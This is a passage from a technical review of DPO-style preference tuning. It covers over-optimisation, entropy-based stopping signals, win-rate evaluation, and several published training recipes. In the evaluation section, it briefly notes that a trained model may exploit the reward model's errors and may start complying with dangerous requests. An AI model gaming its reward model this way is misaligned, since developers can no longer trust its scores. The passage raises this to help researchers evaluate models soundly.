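Among models of the same size, neither the preference loss nor accuracy at ranking pairs had a clear relationship with win rate, so these training statistics did not show where the peak was. Penalising answer length did not prevent the decline.

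Later work confirmed the pattern, but deterioration began at different points. Shi and colleagues found that DPO and IPO could deteriorate after about 1,000 steps, or half an epoch of UltraFeedback. In the SquaredPO experiments, DPO deteriorated only after the first epoch. The safe number of epochs evidently depends on the model, the data, the learning rate and $\beta$, so a number that is safe in one project may not be safe in another.

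In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a ReLU, so that once a pair passes a threshold $\gamma$, its gradient is zero and it stops changing the model. They also found over-optimisation, and report that $\gamma$ plays an essential part. A threshold helps only if pairs reach it early enough. SLiC also has one, at a margin of $1/\beta$, but it over-optimised about as much as DPO in experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. At $\beta = 0.01$ the threshold is 100, which is probably too distant to offer much protection.

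Shi and colleagues propose using the model's predictions to decide when to stop training. At each position, they take the ten most likely next tokens and measure the entropy of their probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chosen one starts with a probability of 0.7. The entropy is then 0.88 bits. As training lowers the chosen token's probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the model's wording becomes more varied. If the probability falls further, to 0.2, the other token dominates and the entropy drops to 0.72 bits. A change from rising to falling entropy can therefore mean that other tokens have become more likely than the chosen ones. With DPO and IPO, this reversal often coincided with the peak in win probability.

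The hinge loss failed differently, with entropy still rising while the ten most likely tokens lost probability as a group, so the model increasingly picked tokens from outside the top ten. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer. A developer who monitored only entropy would miss this, so the total probability of the top tokens is also worth tracking. Both signals take little compute, but matching past peaks doesn't show that a fixed entropy threshold would stop new runs at the right time.

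### What to measure instead

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a formal argument for judging what the model writes. They require an evaluation to respect the preference between two single responses, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only one kind of measure satisfies both conditions, a win rate of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0)\big)\big]$$

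Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. In practice they recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

Chosen likelihood fails the weighting condition badly. Suppose one model gives a chosen response a log-probability of −100 and another gives it −120. A system that picks one of the two models with equal probability for each answer has a win rate halfway between theirs, but its log-probability for the chosen response is −100.7, only 0.7 below the first model's. The drop would be this small even if the second model's answers, which make up half of the system's output, were terrible.

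Win rate is an average, so it can hide rare but serious failures. A model might answer most prompts better but also start complying with dangerous requests. Developers therefore need to separately measure how often the model does what they care about, such as refusing unsafe requests or solving problems correctly, on prompts kept out of training.

They can also check directly where the lost probability went by having the trained model and the reference model answer the same held-out prompts, then scoring every answer under both models. The trained model's answers with a high log-ratio gained the most probability, and the reference model's answers with a very negative log-ratio lost the most. If judges who don't know which is which rate the gainers at least as highly as the losers, the displacement is benign on those prompts. The judges should not include the reward model that labelled the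 training pairs, because the trained model may have learned to exploit its errors.

Smaller effects take more samples to detect. A few dozen prompts would be enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the refusal experiment, but distinguishing a win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 2,400 independent comparisons, far more than the 200 or 500 prompts that many of these papers use. Chosen likelihood is still worth logging because it takes almost no effort, and a sudden drop is a good reason to draw and judge new samples before training continues.

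## Which remedies published training recipes use

Several developers have published their choices of loss, learning rate and preference pairs. Recent recipes that still include a pairwise stage tend to rely on well-chosen pairs and short training, and they use few of the special losses proposed in research papers.

### A strong model's answer against a weak one's

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and settings for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The preference loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the response and has no SFT term:

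$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

The recipe sets $\beta$ to 5, where 0.1 is usual, but applies it to log-probability ratios averaged per token. For two responses of 500 tokens, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.01 in ordinary DPO. All the models trained for one epoch, at learning rates far below those of SFT.

| Model | Pairs | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate |
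|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 150,000 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 32B Think | 200,000 | $10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, merged | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 7B Instruct | 260,000 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

For the Think models, Qwen3 32B generated every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one, so nobody had to judge the pairs. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

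One ablation strongly supports leaving out the SFT term. A development version of the 7B Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses paired with weak ones raised it to 72.9. The teacher, Qwen3 32B, averaged 83.2, so imitation did harm even though the teacher was the stronger model. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from better text during SFT. An SFT term would have trained the model to imitate the same chosen responses that had lowered its average.

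For Instruct, they compared several sources of pairs by their average score on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the earlier Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models' answers, ranked by a GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Strong and weak Qwen3 pairs only | 57.6 |
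| Qwen3 pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Newer models did not help at first, probably because both answers in a pair were now good. Making the rejected answer worse helped, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' argument for pairs with a clear contrast. About two-thirds of the jump in the last row comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, so the improvement is less general than it looks.

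The benefit of pairing responses from a strong and a weak model also depends on the model being trained. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a preference mix made for Olmo 2 raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average score by 3.2 points, while pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it by only 0.2. The best of five such strong-weak combinations raised it by 1.3.

Strong models tend to write longer answers. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. When the chosen response is longer, a length-normalised loss such as SimPO's pushes it up less strongly than it pushes the rejected one down. For chat and multi-turn data, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. They wanted to make the model less wordy, but the filter also makes the two pushes more equal.

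They limited over-optimisation mainly by stopping early. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising. They therefore tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

### SmolLM3 and anchored losses

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, used the same two Qwen3 models to make reasoning pairs for its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. It chose a different loss, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2024. APO compares each response with its own level under the reference model. The version for SmolLM3, APO-zero, is

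$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\rho_w) + \sigma(\beta\rho_l)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the APO-zero loss starts at 0 and can fall as low as −1. If the chosen response drops by 20 log units and the rejected one by 50, the loss falls only to −0.11. If the chosen response instead rises by 15 and the rejected one falls by 15, the loss reaches −0.64. DPO gives both outcomes the same loss because the margin is the same. However, APO-zero does little to raise a chosen response that has already fallen far, because the gradient on that response shrinks to 42% of its initial strength after a fall of 20 log units and to 3% after a fall of 50.

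APO also has a version that deliberately lowers the probability of both responses, for models that already write better answers than the chosen ones. Olmo 3 arguably fits this description, because imitating the chosen responses in its preference pairs made the model worse.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that APO-zero raised IFEval scores by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model. Of the losses compared, it also gave the best overall results outside the training domain. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 169,000 pairs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the SFT rate. In reasoning mode, learning rates above about a tenth of the SFT rate made the model worse, as did using more than 100,000 pairs, though to a lesser extent.

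Hugging Face tested $\beta$ values from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that 0.1 worked best, while lower values left the model worse than before preference tuning. A lower $\beta$ loosens the tie to the reference model, so those models had probably moved too far from it. Hugging Face concludes instead that matching the preference data matters more than staying close to the reference, but its playbook describes the effect of $\beta$ backwards.

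### Other recipes from 2026

Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models by further training open Qwen models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) combine length-normalised DPO with an SFT term, citing likelihood displacement as a reason. They average the SFT term over tokens too, and set its coefficient separately for each dataset. The coefficient is large where answers must match exact facts or a fixed format, and small or zero for style, helpfulness and refusals of malicious requests, where many different answers are acceptable.

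An SFT weight near zero is riskier for refusals than for style. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests it is safe if the rejected response complies with the request, but not if both responses refuse. An SFT term is more useful when the two responses are alike, as they can be in Thomson's pairs. For part of Thomson's data, a judge ranks answers from a pool of models, and the best answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is either the runner-up or the answer from the model being trained, if that answer ranked third or lower. Using the runner-up as the rejected response is the opposite of Olmo 3's approach.

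*Limite 1B* (2026) uses the same length-normalised loss as Olmo 3, also with $\beta = 5$, but for the different reason that a summed log-ratio tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the margin partly reflects length instead of quality. This argument doesn't concern displacement, which length normalisation doesn't prevent, because the average log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses can still fall together.

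By contrast, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on summed log-probabilities with $\beta = 0.5$. This differs from Olmo 3 most for long responses. With two responses of 1,000 tokens each, LLM-jp-4's loss gives the label a probability of 95% at a margin of about 6 log units, while Olmo 3's reaches that probability at about 600. LLM-jp-4's loss therefore weakens the updates early, whereas in Olmo 3 the very low learning rate and short run have to limit how far the model moves.

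When scores fall during DPO, the preference loss may not be the cause. The developers of Instella-MoE trained it on Olmo 3's Think pairs, and its accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and has mechanisms to spread the work evenly among them. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the same recipe caused no such fall in a dense model, which has no separate experts. The developers had configured the balancing mechanisms for much higher learning rates. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

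### Masking and SFT terms in the 2024 recipes

One of Meta's two changes to DPO for Llama 3 was to remove special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the loss for both chosen and rejected responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that leaving them in could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesises that this happens because the loss pushes the same token's probability both up and down.

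Every complete response has an end token, so it is the most extreme case of the shared wording that Yuan and colleagues studied. If the model gives this token a higher probability after the chosen response than after the rejected one, training pushes the token's probability down more strongly than up. Over a whole dataset, this could teach the model not to stop, and the opposite imbalance could teach it to stop too soon. Masking matters less for shared tokens at the start of a response, because the two pushes cancel there in ordinary DPO.

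Meta also added an SFT term with a coefficient of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the chosen responses from losing probability. If the term is length-normalised, as in Pang and colleagues' version, it adds only 4% to DPO's initial gradient on a 100-token chosen response at $\beta = 0.1$.

NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) also starts with DPO and an SFT term. Where no correct answer was available, NVIDIA used a reward model to select examples with good chosen responses, so that the model would not learn to copy poor ones. NVIDIA then ran three rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO, an abbreviation other methods share). It had noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far worse. The method therefore trains the model's implied reward gap between the two responses to approximate the reward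 model's gap, which is small when the responses are nearly tied. NVIDIA kept the SFT term in these rounds, with a coefficient of 0.00001.

The Allen Institute tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO for Tulu 3, a predecessor of Olmo 3's recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. This is direct evidence for choosing length-normalised DPO, but it doesn't show that displacement caused the other two methods to fail.

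### How much a recipe proves

Length normalisation and the SFT term are the only changes to the loss that recur across these developers.

| Change to the loss | Released models |
|---|---|
| Length normalisation | Tulu 3, Olmo 3, Thomson, Limite 1B |
| SFT term | Llama 3, Nemotron-4, Thomson |
| Target taken from a reward model | Nemotron-4 |
| Anchored loss | SmolLM3 |
| Masked formatting tokens | Llama 3 |

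None of these recipes uses C2-DPO, PRO, SquaredPO, DPO-Shift or BDPO. Their absence doesn't show that these losses fail, since most are newer than the practices they would replace and their measured gains are small.

The recurring choices were not made independently, and some may have spread because they worked once and nobody had a reason to change them. Olmo 3 takes its loss from Tulu 3, and Thomson cites Tulu 3 for length normalisation. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* follows Tulu 3's practice and tries only 5 and 10 for $\beta$. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, adopts the same loss and uses $\beta = 5$ for seven of its eight models.

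Meta and Thomson Reuters both say that the SFT term stabilises training. Their experience with large models makes this useful evidence, but a stable run doesn't necessarily produce a better model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also showed that the term's effect varies with the model and settings, so a developer can't infer from Llama 3's recipe that another model needs it.

The evidence is better for limiting the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 use different losses, but in both projects the developers varied these two settings and found that setting either too high could make the model worse.

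### Where reinforcement learning has taken over

Ettinger and colleagues note that most of the recent reasoning-model projects left out preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. The largest Qwen3 models, for example, went through SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a stage that combined the thinking and non-thinking modes, and more general reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from the larger ones.

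Olmo 3 keeps DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores for the 7B Think model on ten benchmarks, with one run per row.

| Training after SFT | Average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 |

DPO improved results on average but slightly weakened instruction following, and reinforcement learning then raised it above its earlier level. In the 32B Instruct model, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 69.7% to 59.8%. Thomson likewise uses its second DPO stage to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which trains it on research tasks with search tools. Hugging Face skipped reinforcement learning for SmolLM3, mainly for lack of time.

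Part of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO may come from training on fresh samples from the model. Hugging Face cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 47.4% on 500 mathematics problems. DPO on a fixed set of pairs raised this to 53.7%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 58.1%. DPO with new samples at every step reached 58.7%, and a version that updated the sampling model only every 100 steps reached 58.9%.
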